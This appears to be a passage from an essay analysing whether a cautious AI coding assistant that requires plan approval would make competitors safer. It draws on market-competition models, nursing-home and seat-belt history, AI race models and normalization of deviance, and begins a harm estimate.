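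| | Entrant's price and share | Rival's price and share | Entrant's income per 100 teams in the market | Rival's income per 100 teams in the market | Average autonomy | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival alone at 0.5 | none | $120, all teams | none | $12,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Entrant at 0, rival stays at 0.5 | $50, 5/12 | $70, 7/12 | $2,083 | $4,083 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Entrant at 0, rival moves to 1 | $120, 1/2 | $120, 1/2 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

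After the rival moves, average autonomy is the same as before the launch, but average harm has doubled. Harm has fallen from 0.25 to 0 for the entrant's half of the market and risen from 0.25 to 1 for the other half. The entrant would not learn of the added harm from its accounts, because its income nearly triples when the rival moves away.

The launch would still reduce harm if the rival moved only slightly, to anywhere below about 0.67. A less cautious assistant would not stop the rival from moving to 1, because in this model the rival gains from that move wherever the entrant stands. If the entrant launched at 0.25 instead, average autonomy would rise to 0.59 and average harm would still be 0.49.

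### The assumptions behind the retreat

The rival moves away to avoid a price war, so the result depends on how the firms set prices. Suppose both products have to cost $100, perhaps because the rented model accounts for most of the expense. Each team then picks the product closer to its preference, and the rival gains by moving closer to the entrant. It would have 75% of the market at 0.5 and 87.5% at 0.25, where average harm would be only about 0.05. The two coding products charge about the same price, which may make imitation more likely. But firms can also compete on price through discounts and more generous usage limits, without changing their advertised prices.

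The rival's response also depends on how the mismatch cost grows with distance. If it rises in proportion to distance, as Hotelling assumed, and the entrant is at 0, a rival at 1 would gain by moving in to about 0.7. If the rival came any closer, no pair of prices would be stable, because the entrant would do better to undercut it and take every customer. With the rival at 0.7, average harm would be about 0.27, close to its level before the launch. The squared cost seems more realistic for approval requests, since a programmer may hardly notice one unwanted prompt but be furious about forty.

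The effect of a cautious launch also depends on where the rival starts. The rival's agent in the coding example already runs commands without asking, so it is near 1 and has little room to become less cautious. If it was at 1 before the launch and stays there, a launch at 0 cuts average harm from 1 to 0.5. A lone seller would not choose 1 in this model, but a real company might if most of its buyers wanted autonomy or if other companies already occupied the middle.

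Because preferences are spread evenly, the rival has plenty of customers near 1. If most teams wanted something around 0.5 and very few wanted an agent that never asks, the rival would lose more sales by moving to 1 and would probably stop before reaching it.

Finally, the doubling of harm comes from squaring autonomy. If harm rose in direct proportion to autonomy, the launch and the rival's move would leave the average unchanged at 0.5. If harm rose quickly at first and then levelled off, as the square root of autonomy does, the average would fall from 0.71 to 0.5. That could happen if most of the danger came from letting an agent touch the live database at all, and little from how long it then worked alone. The entrant therefore needs to know which steps towards autonomy cause accidents before it can tell how bad the rival's move would be.

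### The customer who nearly leaves

The line model treats autonomy as a matter of taste, but effective review may be more like quality, which every buyer wants and some will pay more for. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) explains why a firm can choose the wrong quality even for its own customers. When a firm that charges everyone the same price improves its product, it can raise the price only by as much as the marginal buyer, who is close to not buying, will accept. That increase doesn't reflect how much other buyers value the improvement.

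Suppose an approval step costs the rival $10 a month per team. The average team would pay $20 for it, but the teams that are about to cancel would pay only $5. To keep those teams, the rival could raise its price by only $5, so it would lose $5 a month on every team. It therefore leaves the step out, even though the step is worth twice its cost to the average team. If the teams about to cancel value review more than the rest, the rival can make the opposite mistake and add a step that costs more than it is worth to the average team. To correct either mistake, a regulator would need to know how much the average team values the step, which Spence pointed out is hard to find out.

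Entry changes which customers the rival is most likely to lose. Before entry, these might be teams that barely need a coding agent. After entry, they are teams that almost prefer the entrant's assistant, and they probably care more about review than the rival's other customers do. This gives the rival a reason to add review, but it also has a reason to reduce it, because it wants to avoid a price war. Either reason can be stronger.

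Laine and Ma (2017), in *Quality and competition between public and private firms*, studied competition between a public firm, which tries to maximise the total benefit to buyers minus the cost of production, and a private firm, which maximises profit. The firms choose their qualities at the same time, then their prices. The public firm sets its price so that the two products differ in price by as much as they differ in cost. Each buyer then chooses the higher-quality product only if the extra quality is worth the extra cost to them.

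In a simple case, quality is the number of units of effective review. Teams' valuations of each unit are spread evenly between $10 and $20, and each unit costs slightly more to provide than the last, with the tenth costing about $10 and the twentieth about $20. The best arrangement gives 12.5 units to the half of teams that care less and 17.5 to the half that care more, since the two groups value a unit at $12.50 and $17.50 on average. If the public firm supplies the more careful product, it chooses 17.5. A private rival that aimed only to please its marginal buyer would choose 15, but it goes lower because a wider gap between the products lets it charge more. With this spread of valuations, it chooses exactly 12.5, which is the best level for its own customers.

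Two profit-seeking firms would move much further apart, to 7.5 and 22.5. Even if the entrant fixed its own design at 17.5, a rival facing profit-seeking prices would drop to about 5.8. When the rival lowers its quality, a profit-seeking entrant charges more, so few of the rival's customers switch. For the same drop in quality, the rival loses three times as many customers to an entrant that follows the public firm's pricing rule. The entrant's prices can therefore affect the rival's design as much as the entrant's approval step does, and investors who expect growth may not let the entrant keep its prices low.

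The exact correction works only when valuations are evenly spread and for a few other distributions. Laine and Ma found that for most distributions, both firms provide too much quality or both provide too little. Their public firm is also willing to give up profit to benefit all buyers, including its competitor's, unlike a founder who merely likes approval steps.

Even a perfect result for buyers would not account for harm to the people described in a firm's records. Suppose each unit of review also saved those people $3 per team. The best levels of review would then rise to 15.5 and 20.5, and competition for software teams would not bring the rival's product up to its new best level.

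Legal liability would make a company pay for part of this harm. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) worked out when a single company facing such liability would release a possibly unsafe AI product at the right time. The company ignores the harm it does not pay for, but it also ignores the benefit its customers get beyond the price. These two effects cancel only if the ratio of uncompensated harm to liability equals the ratio of customers' benefit to profit. For example, if customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, society must bear $2 of uncompensated harm for every $1 of liability. If society bears $10 instead, the company will tend to release too early.

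Choi and colleagues then added a competitor to their analysis, which suggests that the rival might change its release date as well as its design. When being first wins a lasting share of the market, both companies may test their products for less time than they would if they planned together. In some cases, one company's release makes the other more eager to release immediately. The entrant's careful assistant could therefore lead the rival to release its next agent before it has finished testing. A company may instead wait and let its competitor's customers discover the dangers first.

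### Non-profit and for-profit nursing homes

Either response is possible in theory, so evidence from a real market is useful. The nursing home market is a good case because firms with different aims have competed in it for decades, and families often struggle to judge the care before choosing a home.

Non-profit nursing homes seem to provide better care to their own residents than for-profit ones. Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) studied US patients who entered a nursing home after a hospital stay in 2004 and 2005. Sicker patients might prefer one type of home, so the researchers used how much closer each patient lived to one type than the other. This difference in distance affects where a patient goes but presumably not how ill they are. Patients in non-profit homes had fewer hospital stays over the next 30 days and improved more in mobility, pain and everyday functioning. Their better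 care corresponds to the benefit for the entrant's own customers.

The effect on competitors is closer to premise 5. Grabowski and Hirth (2003) tested whether for-profit nursing homes give better care where non-profits have a larger share of the market. A simple comparison could mislead, because a rich county might attract non-profits and also demand better care from everyone. So they used instrumental variables, factors that change the non-profit share but should not affect quality in any other way. They found that a larger non-profit share improved quality in for-profit homes and in the market as a whole.

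Grabowski and Hirth thought this fitted the idea that families who cannot judge quality use non-profit status as a signal of it. If those families choose non-profits, the for-profit homes have to improve because they are left competing for families who can tell good care from bad. A cautious AI product could have a similar effect if buyers who could not assess an agent's safety chose the cautious product for its reputation. The rival would then be left with customers who test what they buy.

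German long-term care homes provide evidence of rival firms serving different parts of a market. Grant, Kesternich and Van Biesebroeck (2019), in *Entry Decisions and Asymmetric Competition Between Non-Profit and For-Profit Homes*, used records of every such home in the country between 1999 and 2013, when the number rose from 7,594 to 10,200. They estimated how much a new competitor hurts existing homes by comparing how many homes of each type local markets of different sizes could support. Non-profit and for-profit homes do compete, but a home loses much more to a competitor of its own type. For-profit homes in particular behaved as if they were in a separate part of the market.

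For the entrant, this weakens premise 1 more than premise 5. If AI products compete in the same way, a new assistant with an approval step will take most of its customers from other assistants with approval steps. Suppose 70 of its 100 teams would otherwise have used a similar product. The launch can then protect at most 30 teams from the rival's agent. It may also discourage another cautious company from entering, since homes in Germany most strongly deterred entry by others of their own type.

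The separation shrank over time, and by the end of the period for-profit homes chose locations in much the same way as the more established non-profits. Grant and colleagues suggested that firms may have learned to accommodate new competitors and avoid strong price competition. This convergence in location does not mean that the care became equally good. Their data showed no systematic quality difference between the two types to begin with.

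Another German study, *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, did find a difference. For-profit homes charged less on average and provided lower quality. In four of six categories of care, the gap in quality remained after accounting for price. It was widest among cheap homes and almost disappeared among expensive ones, so the for-profit homes seem to have competed mainly on cost. In the Netherlands, according to *For-Profit Nursing Homes in the Netherlands*, for-profit homes tend to be small and to focus on people with high incomes. A competitor that sets itself apart from a cautious product need not become less safe, because it may choose to differ in price, size or clientele.

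For-profits also influence non-profits. Bowblis, Brunt and Grabowski (2016), in *Competitive Spillovers and Regulatory Exploitation by Skilled Nursing Facilities*, examined the codes that US nursing homes use to bill Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Non-profits were less likely to put patients in the categories that pay most, but both types used those categories more as for-profits came to dominate a market. Horwitz and Nichols found something similar in hospitals. Where for-profits were common, non-profits were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones. A cautious entrant whose rivals sell more autonomous products may likewise make its own product more autonomous.

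Some of this evidence applies to AI better than the rest. Grabowski and Hirth measured the effect of non-profit nursing homes' market share, so one more home, or a coding assistant with a few hundred customers, may have no detectable influence. The entrant could have a large share only in a narrow market, such as coding tools for hospitals. A competitor also cannot quickly become a non-profit, whereas an AI rival can quickly add an approval screen that users click through without reading. Buyers who took the screen as a sign of safety would then reward a rival whose review was only nominal.

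A measured catch rate for planted faults would be harder to fake. Grant and colleagues cite research finding that competition and public information about quality reinforced each other among nursing homes, so publishing the rate might put more pressure on the rival to imitate. That pressure would still be weaker than among nursing homes, where poor care mainly hurts the residents whose families chose the home.

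### Commitments that lead competitors to slow down

Companies that train frontier models face a different kind of competition, in which each wants to finish first. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

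More competitors make this race more dangerous, because each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Beyond a certain number, the firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe that someone else causes, so it may as well try to win. A cautious firm that enters the race also adds a competitor, so it makes the race safer only if it makes the others more careful by enough to outweigh the added danger.

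In the model, if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, as the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains. Being a little late is less risky for them, so they can invest more in safety. The race becomes safer, and every firm may be better off. A government project designed for safety could have the same effect on private companies, which is why Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list cautious public entry among the policies that can help in some circumstances.

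The firms in this model make their decisions only once, so the model does not explain how a company could make such a commitment believable over several years. Announcing a commitment changes little if a competitor expects the company to abandon it after falling behind. At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

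For a company's caution to slow its competitors, they need to be able to see whether it has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two firms that each choose when to stop developing a dangerous technology and cannot restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows the other will notice and stop too. If each takes long enough to find out that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster.

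Rivals also need to believe that the company is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for each firm to suspect that the other would never stop, whatever happened. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. Better monitoring does not always help in this case, because it lets each firm lose little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. With a lot of trust, two firms that are both willing to stop almost certainly do.

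A firm that can restart at any time is also tempted to advance in secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down whenever they like while safety research advances at a steady pace. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low and keep to a safer pace when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 would therefore reassure competitors more if they could also see what the company was developing internally.

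The entrant's commitment is easier to observe, because the rival can buy the coding assistant and check whether it still asks for approval. The rival can be less sure what the entrant will do later, so the entrant would have to make its decision hard to reverse. It could promise customers a refund and help with switching to another product if it removes the approval step, or let an outside body veto the removal. It could also have someone else run the test with planted faults and publish the results, so that a later manager could not quietly stop the testing.

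But a believable commitment does not always make competitors more careful. In the race to AGI, a slower competitor reduces the pressure to hurry. On the line, however, an entrant that has committed to staying at 0 will never compete for the teams that want an agent to work alone, so the rival can charge them more and build entirely for them. Before committing, the entrant should find out why the rival loses sales. If buyers leave because they want to approve plans, the rival has a reason to copy the assistant. If they leave over price, it has a reason to make its product more different from the assistant.

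## How one product's design becomes a usage norm

A rival may copy the entrant's approval step to win back customers, then drop it once those customers stop asking for it. The step is more likely to last if people come to see it as the normal way to work with an agent, whichever product they use.

### What counts as a usage norm

A usage norm applies to a particular task and group of people. Among software teams that let agents change live databases, reading the agent's plan first is the norm if most teams do it when they are free not to, and if most would expect an explanation from a team that didn't. Without that expectation, it is only a common habit. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri similarly defines social norms as rules people follow because they believe enough others follow them and enough others think they should.

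Market share is a poor measure of whether a product has created a norm. The entrant could sell to 60% of software teams without creating a norm of reading plans, if most of those teams approved them unread, and it could create that norm with only 2% of teams as customers if teams using other products began to read plans. A company's stated policy is also a poor measure, because a bank's programmers can ignore an order to read every plan without the bank ever finding out.

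A legal rule can also exist without a matching norm. Germany required drivers to wear seat belts in 1976, but many people saw the law as an attack on their freedom. According to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, published by the German patent office (DPMA), only about 60% wore belts until August 1984, when a fine of 40 marks raised the share to over 90%.

Evidence that a norm has shifted has to come from people who never bought the entrant's product. The best sign would be the rival's customers turning on a plan step that the rival leaves off by default. Other signs would be buyers starting to ask every vendor for the step and accident reports starting to list an unread plan as a cause. If the rival's customers read plans only while its default requires them to, the norm has not shifted.

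The entrant also needs a comparison before it takes credit for a change among the rival's teams. Suppose it sells in Germany but not in France. The share of the rival's teams that read plans rises from 20% to 35% in Germany and from 20% to 30% in France. Ten of the 15 points in Germany would probably have come without the entrant, so it can claim only the other five.

### Defaults and the habits they form

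The entrant's assistant may be the first agent many programmers use. If it shows a plan by default, some will come to rely on reading plans and will look for the same step when they change jobs. The rival then sees more of its users turning on the planning step and may make it the default for everyone, including people who have never heard of the entrant.

Seat belts provide decades of data on whether people form a habit because a product comes with a feature. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in the front seats of its cars in Sweden in 1959. *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (Bohlin, 1977), written by the Volvo engineer who designed the belt, reports that only 25% to 30% of people in the front seats of Volvos wore it by 1965–66, and about 40% by 1971–72. Use reached about 70% in recent models before Sweden made wearing the belt compulsory in January 1975, and over 90%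 in Volvos generally afterwards.

Installing belts alone achieved even less in the United States. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that US manufacturers had put lap belts in the front seats of all new cars by 1964 or 1965, but only about 11% of drivers wore a belt around 1980. New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them in 1984, and nearly every state had one by the end of 1995. Use reached 58% in 1994 and 86% in 2012.

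Small changes in design did affect behaviour. In Volvos, a reel that let the belt move with its wearer raised use by 25%, and a "fasten seat belt" reminder raised it by 64%. In some older US cars with separate lap and shoulder belts, only 15% to 25% of people who fastened the lap belt also fastened the shoulder belt. Once a single buckle fastened both, almost everyone who buckled up wore both. The entrant could likewise build review into something programmers already do, such as describing the task, instead of adding another screen.

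Pushing users too hard can backfire. From September 1973, new US cars with ordinary belts would not start until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Motorists were furious, Congress banned the requirement, and NHTSA removed it in October 1974. Similarly, most Claude Code users had switched off at least some permission prompts while those were the default. An approval step can also create the wrong habit because, unlike a seat belt, it protects users only if they pay attention to it. A programmer who has learned to click "approve" with little review will do the same in the next product.

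### Buyers who require the feature

A large customer can spread a design faster than individual users can. Suppose a bank likes the entrant's plan step and requires one in every coding agent it buys. Each vendor that wants the contract has to build the step, and may find it cheaper to include it in every copy than to maintain two versions.

Seat belts in Sweden started with the State Power Board, which bought cars but did not make them. *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (Bohlin, 1981) recounts that the Board set up a small team in 1956 to reduce injuries in accidents involving its own vehicles. By 1957 the team had settled on a belt with a single strap, which soon ran diagonally across the chest. This design became the most common seat belt in Sweden and the rest of Europe, and remained so until the mid-1960s.

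The US government has also used its purchases in this way. In 1964, Congress told the General Services Administration, which buys the government's cars, to set safety standards for them. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, NHTSA's first standards for all new cars were essentially adaptations of earlier government standards, presumably these purchasing rules. In 1985, the General Services Administration agreed to buy 5,000 Fords with driver airbags, a year before NHTSA began to phase in airbags or other automatic protection for all new cars.

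These buyers were public bodies with large fleets, whereas a small software firm usually has to take whatever a vendor offers. A vendor can also limit the effect by selling a special version to the customer that asked for it. The wording of the requirement matters too. A vendor can easily satisfy a rule that "a person must approve each plan" by adding a button, but a requirement that programmers catch 30% of planted faults in a trial would call for effective review.

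### Shared technical standards

Companies that make similar products often agree on how a feature should work so that parts from different suppliers fit together. The standard may start as a minimum that a few firms accept. Suppliers then build parts to meet it, other firms buy those parts, and a regulator may eventually make the standard law.

US car doors followed this course. The Society of Automotive Engineers issued a voluntary standard for door latches in 1962 and nearly doubled the required strength in 1965. NHTSA then made the standard mandatory for cars built from January 1968. In the crash records that Kahane cites, a door came open in 43% of crashes involving cars built before 1956, 28% for cars from 1956 to 1961, and 12% for cars from 1967 and 1968. Almost half of this improvement came before the voluntary standard, because manufacturers had introduced safer latches in 1955 and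 1956. The standard may have spread and extended an improvement already under way.

International standards can spread a design much more widely. *Buckling up to save lives* (UN News, 2023) reported that the 52 nations in a UN agreement on vehicle rules apply the agreement's seat belt regulation as national law. Manufacturers in those nations have to meet the regulation whether or not their customers care about seat belts.

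Standards can also entrench a mistake. Sweden's 1967 rules required belt reels to lock at such a slight pull that they often jammed while people were putting the belt on. The public complained, and the authorities changed the locking threshold in 1970. In 1981, Bohlin still thought official tests of reels did not match the forces in real crashes, and he worried about how many unsuitable reels had passed.

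AI agents already have a comparable standard, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 as a common way to connect models to tools. OpenAI and Google later adopted it. Its early versions recommended, but did not require, that a person always be able to refuse the use of a tool, so a product could follow the protocol and still run commands without asking. A standard for plan approval would have to define what a plan must list and when an agent must ask again. Companies that sell unsupervised agents would help write it, and would have good reason to keep it vague.

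### Common practice as the measure of care

When a product injures someone, a court may ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and part of the evidence is what other companies in the industry do. If most coding agents show a plan before they work on a live database, the maker of one that doesn't will have trouble explaining why. Its insurer may require the step even before anyone sues.

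A single careful company can sometimes be enough for a court to expect a precaution that isn't yet the norm. In 1928, two tugboats off the US east coast lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. The tugs had no working radios, and only one company in the trade supplied radios to its crews. In 1932, an appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because radios were cheap and reliable and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The entrant's assistant could likewise show that plan approval is practical and affordable.

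Meeting the legal minimum is not always a defence. A federal rule once let US carmakers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for the inner rear seats. Mazda chose the lap belt, and a family sued over that choice. In 2011 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal rule did not block such suits, but it did not decide whether Mazda had been careless.

Regulators can also base rules on common practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of these voluntary practices legal requirements. The frameworks cover the risks of frontier models, so they are only an indirect precedent for an approval step in a coding assistant.

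This way of spreading a design depends on traceable accidents that lead to lawsuits. It fails if customers sign away their right to sue, or if nobody can tell whether reading the agent's plan would have prevented the loss. It can also work against the entrant, because if nearly every company lets agents run unsupervised, a defendant can cite that as the custom, and many courts will give it weight.

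### Why an early lead sometimes lasts

An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of events as well as the merits of the options. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this can happen when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

Suppose half of all software teams would pay $30 a month extra for an agent with plan approval, and the other half would pay $30 extra for one without it. Suppose also that each team that adopts a design makes it worth $1 a month more to later teams, because there are more plug-ins, tutorials and trained staff. Teams choose one at a time, in random order. Once one design is 31 teams ahead, even teams that prefer the other design will choose it, so it wins the rest of the market. If the two designs start level, each has a 50% chance of winning. If plan approval starts ten teams ahead, its chance is 41 in 62, or about 66%.

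That advantage depends on teams' preferences being almost evenly split. If 55% of teams prefer no approval, the chance that plan approval wins falls to about 1.5%, despite its ten-team lead. A rich rival could also win the whole market by giving free subscriptions to 41 teams, which would turn the entrant's ten-team lead into a 31-team deficit.

Both problems are among Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's doubts about favouring safer approaches to AI, a strategy they call differential paradigm development. They therefore suggest investing enough early on to give a promising approach a serious chance, but do not recommend investing heavily in one that would already have taken off if it was going to.

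An application can become such an approach if later products build on it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest building the preferred design, developing measurements that favour it, persuading people outside research to ask for a feature it provides easily, and changing incentives through subsidies, taxes or regulation. Published results from the test with planted faults would be one such measurement, and could help every company with effective review even if the entrant lost the market.

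### Volvo's belt and its free patent

Volvo's seat belt is a popular example of a company giving up an advantage to make everyone safer. Volvo Trucks' safety director told the trade magazine CCJ that Volvo "immediately gave free use of our patent to all manufacturers" (*Three-point safety belt turns 50*). The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction found the story well documented.

Other manufacturers were slow to accept the offer. By 1962, more than 60% of cars in Sweden had some kind of belt in the front, and Bohlin thought that Volvo's decision to make belts standard had put pressure on its competitors. But most of these belts were the Power Board's diagonal type, and until the mid-1960s almost all three-point belts were in Volvos. The belt maker Klippan adopted Volvo's approach in 1964. Volkswagen made three-point belts standard in 1968, and BMW and Mercedes apparently did the same. US manufacturers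 kept separate lap and shoulder belts until a federal rule forced them to change in September 1973.

Law therefore did much to make the belt a norm, but Volvo influenced the law. Swedish rules issued in 1966 adopted a good deal of its 1959 design and banned the diagonal belt from seats next to a door. In 1967, Volvo published a study of more than 28,000 accidents, which found that the belt prevented about half of injuries at higher speeds and more than half at lower speeds. Bohlin believed this study was decisive when the US government was deciding whether to keep its new shoulder belt rule and when Australia was considering compulsory wearing. He was not a neutral judge, but regulators could not have learned from the patent how well the belt prevented injuries. An entrant that wants to influence rules may likewise do more by publishing accident data than by giving away its approval screen.

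Without Volvo, drivers would probably still have got a three-point belt. Klippan had applied for a patent on one in 1957, and the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says the office was unsure whether Bohlin's belt was new enough to patent. The earlier type had a buckle on a short strap, which let the lap belt slide up over the soft part of the abdomen. Many manufacturers preferred it because it was easier to install. Researchers later reported frequent and serious abdominal injuries from it, while Volvo found very few in about 25,000 accidents involving its own belts. The history fits the design argument well because the belt others would have supplied was more dangerous.

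The usual claim that the free patent saved a million lives is much weaker. The figure is Volvo Cars' estimate, which the company said in a press release was based on its own data and studies from selected countries. Volvo Cars' *The 3-point safety belt has saved more than a million lives* says that nobody can give an exact number because there are no coordinated global statistics. Another Volvo Cars release gave 123,000 without specifying a country. NHTSA estimated that seat belts saved 329,715 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), but that covers every kind of seat belt.

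All of these figures count people saved by belts, regardless of who made the belts or what would have happened without Volvo. Kahane estimates that even a lap belt cuts front-seat deaths in cars by 27%, so an older design would have saved some of the same people. To estimate Volvo's own contribution, we would need to know how much sooner the better belt arrived because of Volvo and how much safer it was than the likely alternative. To use invented numbers, if Volvo brought the belt forward by three years and it saved 2,000 extra lives in each of them, Volvo's contribution would be 6,000 lives, which shows how far the true figure could be from a million.

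### Cameras that watch the driver

Partly automated cars have the same problem as coding agents, because a person has to supervise a system that usually works. Tesla launched Autopilot in October 2015. It steered and braked on motorways, and sensed hands on the wheel to check that the driver was paying attention. In May 2016, a driver in Florida died when neither he nor Autopilot braked for a lorry crossing the road. In September 2017, US accident investigators asked carmakers to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention.

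That same autumn, General Motors launched Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera checks that they are watching the road. In 2021, Ford launched a similar system and Tesla began using its cabin camera to monitor drivers.

It is hard to tell who copied whom. Toyota had put a camera facing the driver in some Lexus cars in 2006, and specialist suppliers were selling the technology to several manufacturers. Regulators also pressed manufacturers to monitor drivers. In December 2023, after a NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. EU rules adopted in 2019 require a warning system for distracted drivers in all new cars from July 2026, including cars without automated steering. Cameras would therefore probably have become common without General Motors, though perhaps a few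 years later in partly automated cars.

The cameras spread faster than effective monitoring. In 2024, a US institute funded by insurers rated the safeguards poor in 11 of 14 partly automated driving systems, and only marginal in Super Cruise. General Motors also used the camera to let drivers do less, because it made hands-free driving defensible. Similarly, if an entrant adds a good safeguard to an AI agent, its customers or its own managers may treat the safeguard as permission to give the agent more autonomy.

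### WhatsApp and Signal

Signal's encryption reached more than a billion people who had never installed the messaging app. Signal's small team designed a form of end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, and published it for others to use. In November 2014, WhatsApp announced that it was adding the design with the Signal developers' help. By April 2016, WhatsApp encrypted every message this way by default.

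WhatsApp clearly copied its encryption from Signal, and no law required it to. Brazilian judges even had WhatsApp blocked several times in 2015 and 2016 because it did not hand over users' data. Other companies followed more cautiously. Facebook Messenger offered Signal's encryption as an option in 2016 but began making it the default for personal chats only in December 2023.

WhatsApp might have encrypted its messages without Signal. Apple's iMessage had used end-to-end encryption since 2011, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance had made privacy a selling point. But WhatsApp would have had to design its own system or wait for another, and many systems that companies designed themselves have had serious flaws. Signal probably helped WhatsApp encrypt its messages sooner and better, though nobody can measure by how much.

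The entrant's approval step is unlikely to spread this easily. WhatsApp's users benefited from encryption without doing anything, whereas users of the approval step have to spend time reading each plan. A single company could also change the default for a billion people at once. An automated check on dangerous commands is much more like Signal's encryption, because it works without the user's attention. If the entrant published a good check for other companies to use, that check might protect more people than the approval step would.

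### Making agents acceptable

A cautious product can also spread the use of agents in general. Suppose a hospital has banned coding agents because it fears for its patients' records. It then buys the entrant's assistant because a person approves each plan. A year later, its managers are comfortable with agents and switch to the rival's because it is faster. Other hospitals hear that the first one uses an agent, and some buy the rival's product straight away.

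Bengio and colleagues write that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and hold back its adoption, which they see as a reason to manage the risks so that people can have the benefits. But if distrust keeps agents out of places where they would do damage, a product that removes that distrust also removes some protection.

Even a small effect can matter. In the running example, the launch prevents a net 100 accidents a year, and a team with the rival's agent has five accidents a year. If the entrant's good reputation persuades 20 other teams to adopt the rival's agent when they would otherwise have used none, their accidents cancel the whole gain. Many of those teams might have adopted an agent within a year or two anyway, which would limit the harm. The entrant can look for this effect by asking customers whether they had previously banned agents and finding out what those who leave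 buy next.

### Success that loosens standards

A long run without accidents can weaken the norm that helped to prevent them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. When people repeatedly break a safety norm and nothing terrible happens, they can come to see the violation as normal, even if nobody is reckless or dishonest. NASA and its contractor had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. By the night before the disaster, engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when its supporters should have had to prove that it was safe.

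Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that companies building AI are prone to the same drift. They identify four causes:

- Commercial pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Past success gives false reassurance.
- Divisions within an organisation keep warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Outside overseers become too close to the companies they oversee, as happened when Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX.

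They add that AI has no mature safety standard to measure against, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline.

Barkett and colleagues wrote about false reassurance at companies that develop AI, but it could affect a software team in much the same way. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a disastrous step. A team that approves 300 plans unread has a 74% chance of seeing no disaster, in which case it will probably conclude that reading them is a waste of time. Even if one plan in 100 were disastrous, about one team in 20 would approve 300 without seeing a disaster. A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety once the team switches to a new version of the model.

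Good review can lead to the same mistake. If programmers catch the dangerous plans, the team sees a year without accidents and may credit the agent, then remove the review that prevented them. The entrant can make this less likely by logging the dangerous plans that people stopped and showing the log to anyone who wants to turn approval off. Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend treating past success as precedent but not proof, and requiring new safety evidence for each more capable generation of systems.

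Barkett and colleagues have limited evidence that AI companies are already drifting. They chose the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also concede that looser rules may be a sign of learning. They suggest checking whether rules change after new safety information, which would point to learning, or after competitors' moves, which would point to drift.

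By that test, Anthropic's decision to replace manual approval with an automated check in Claude Code looks more like learning than drift, because the company first ran an experiment in which the check did much better than people. The case is less clear because Anthropic also benefits commercially from fewer interruptions. A rival that dropped its approval step the week after a competitor did, without testing anything, would be a much clearer example of drift.

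## Putting design and revenue into one estimate

A founder deciding whether to launch has to weigh four effects: safer work for some customers, new risks for others, a change in how everyone else uses AI, and a change in the money that reaches model companies. By estimating all four as numbers, the founder can work out how wrong each guess would have to be to change the decision, even though the guesses are no more certain than before.

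### The four terms

The estimate counts one year of serious incidents, such as the permanent loss of a firm's records. It leaves out incidents that would also have happened if people had done the work by hand.

| Term | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided on diverted tasks | Tasks the entrant takes from the rival, times the difference between their incident rates | *Nd*(*x* − *y*) |
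| Harm added on new tasks | Tasks that no AI product would otherwise have done, times the entrant's incident rate | *N*(1 − *d*)*y* |
| Spillover | Tasks that all other products handle, times the rise in their incident rate that the launch causes | *Ms* |
| Change in money reaching model companies | What the entrant pays them, minus what the rival would have paid them to serve the diverted customers | *R*(*f* − *dg*) |

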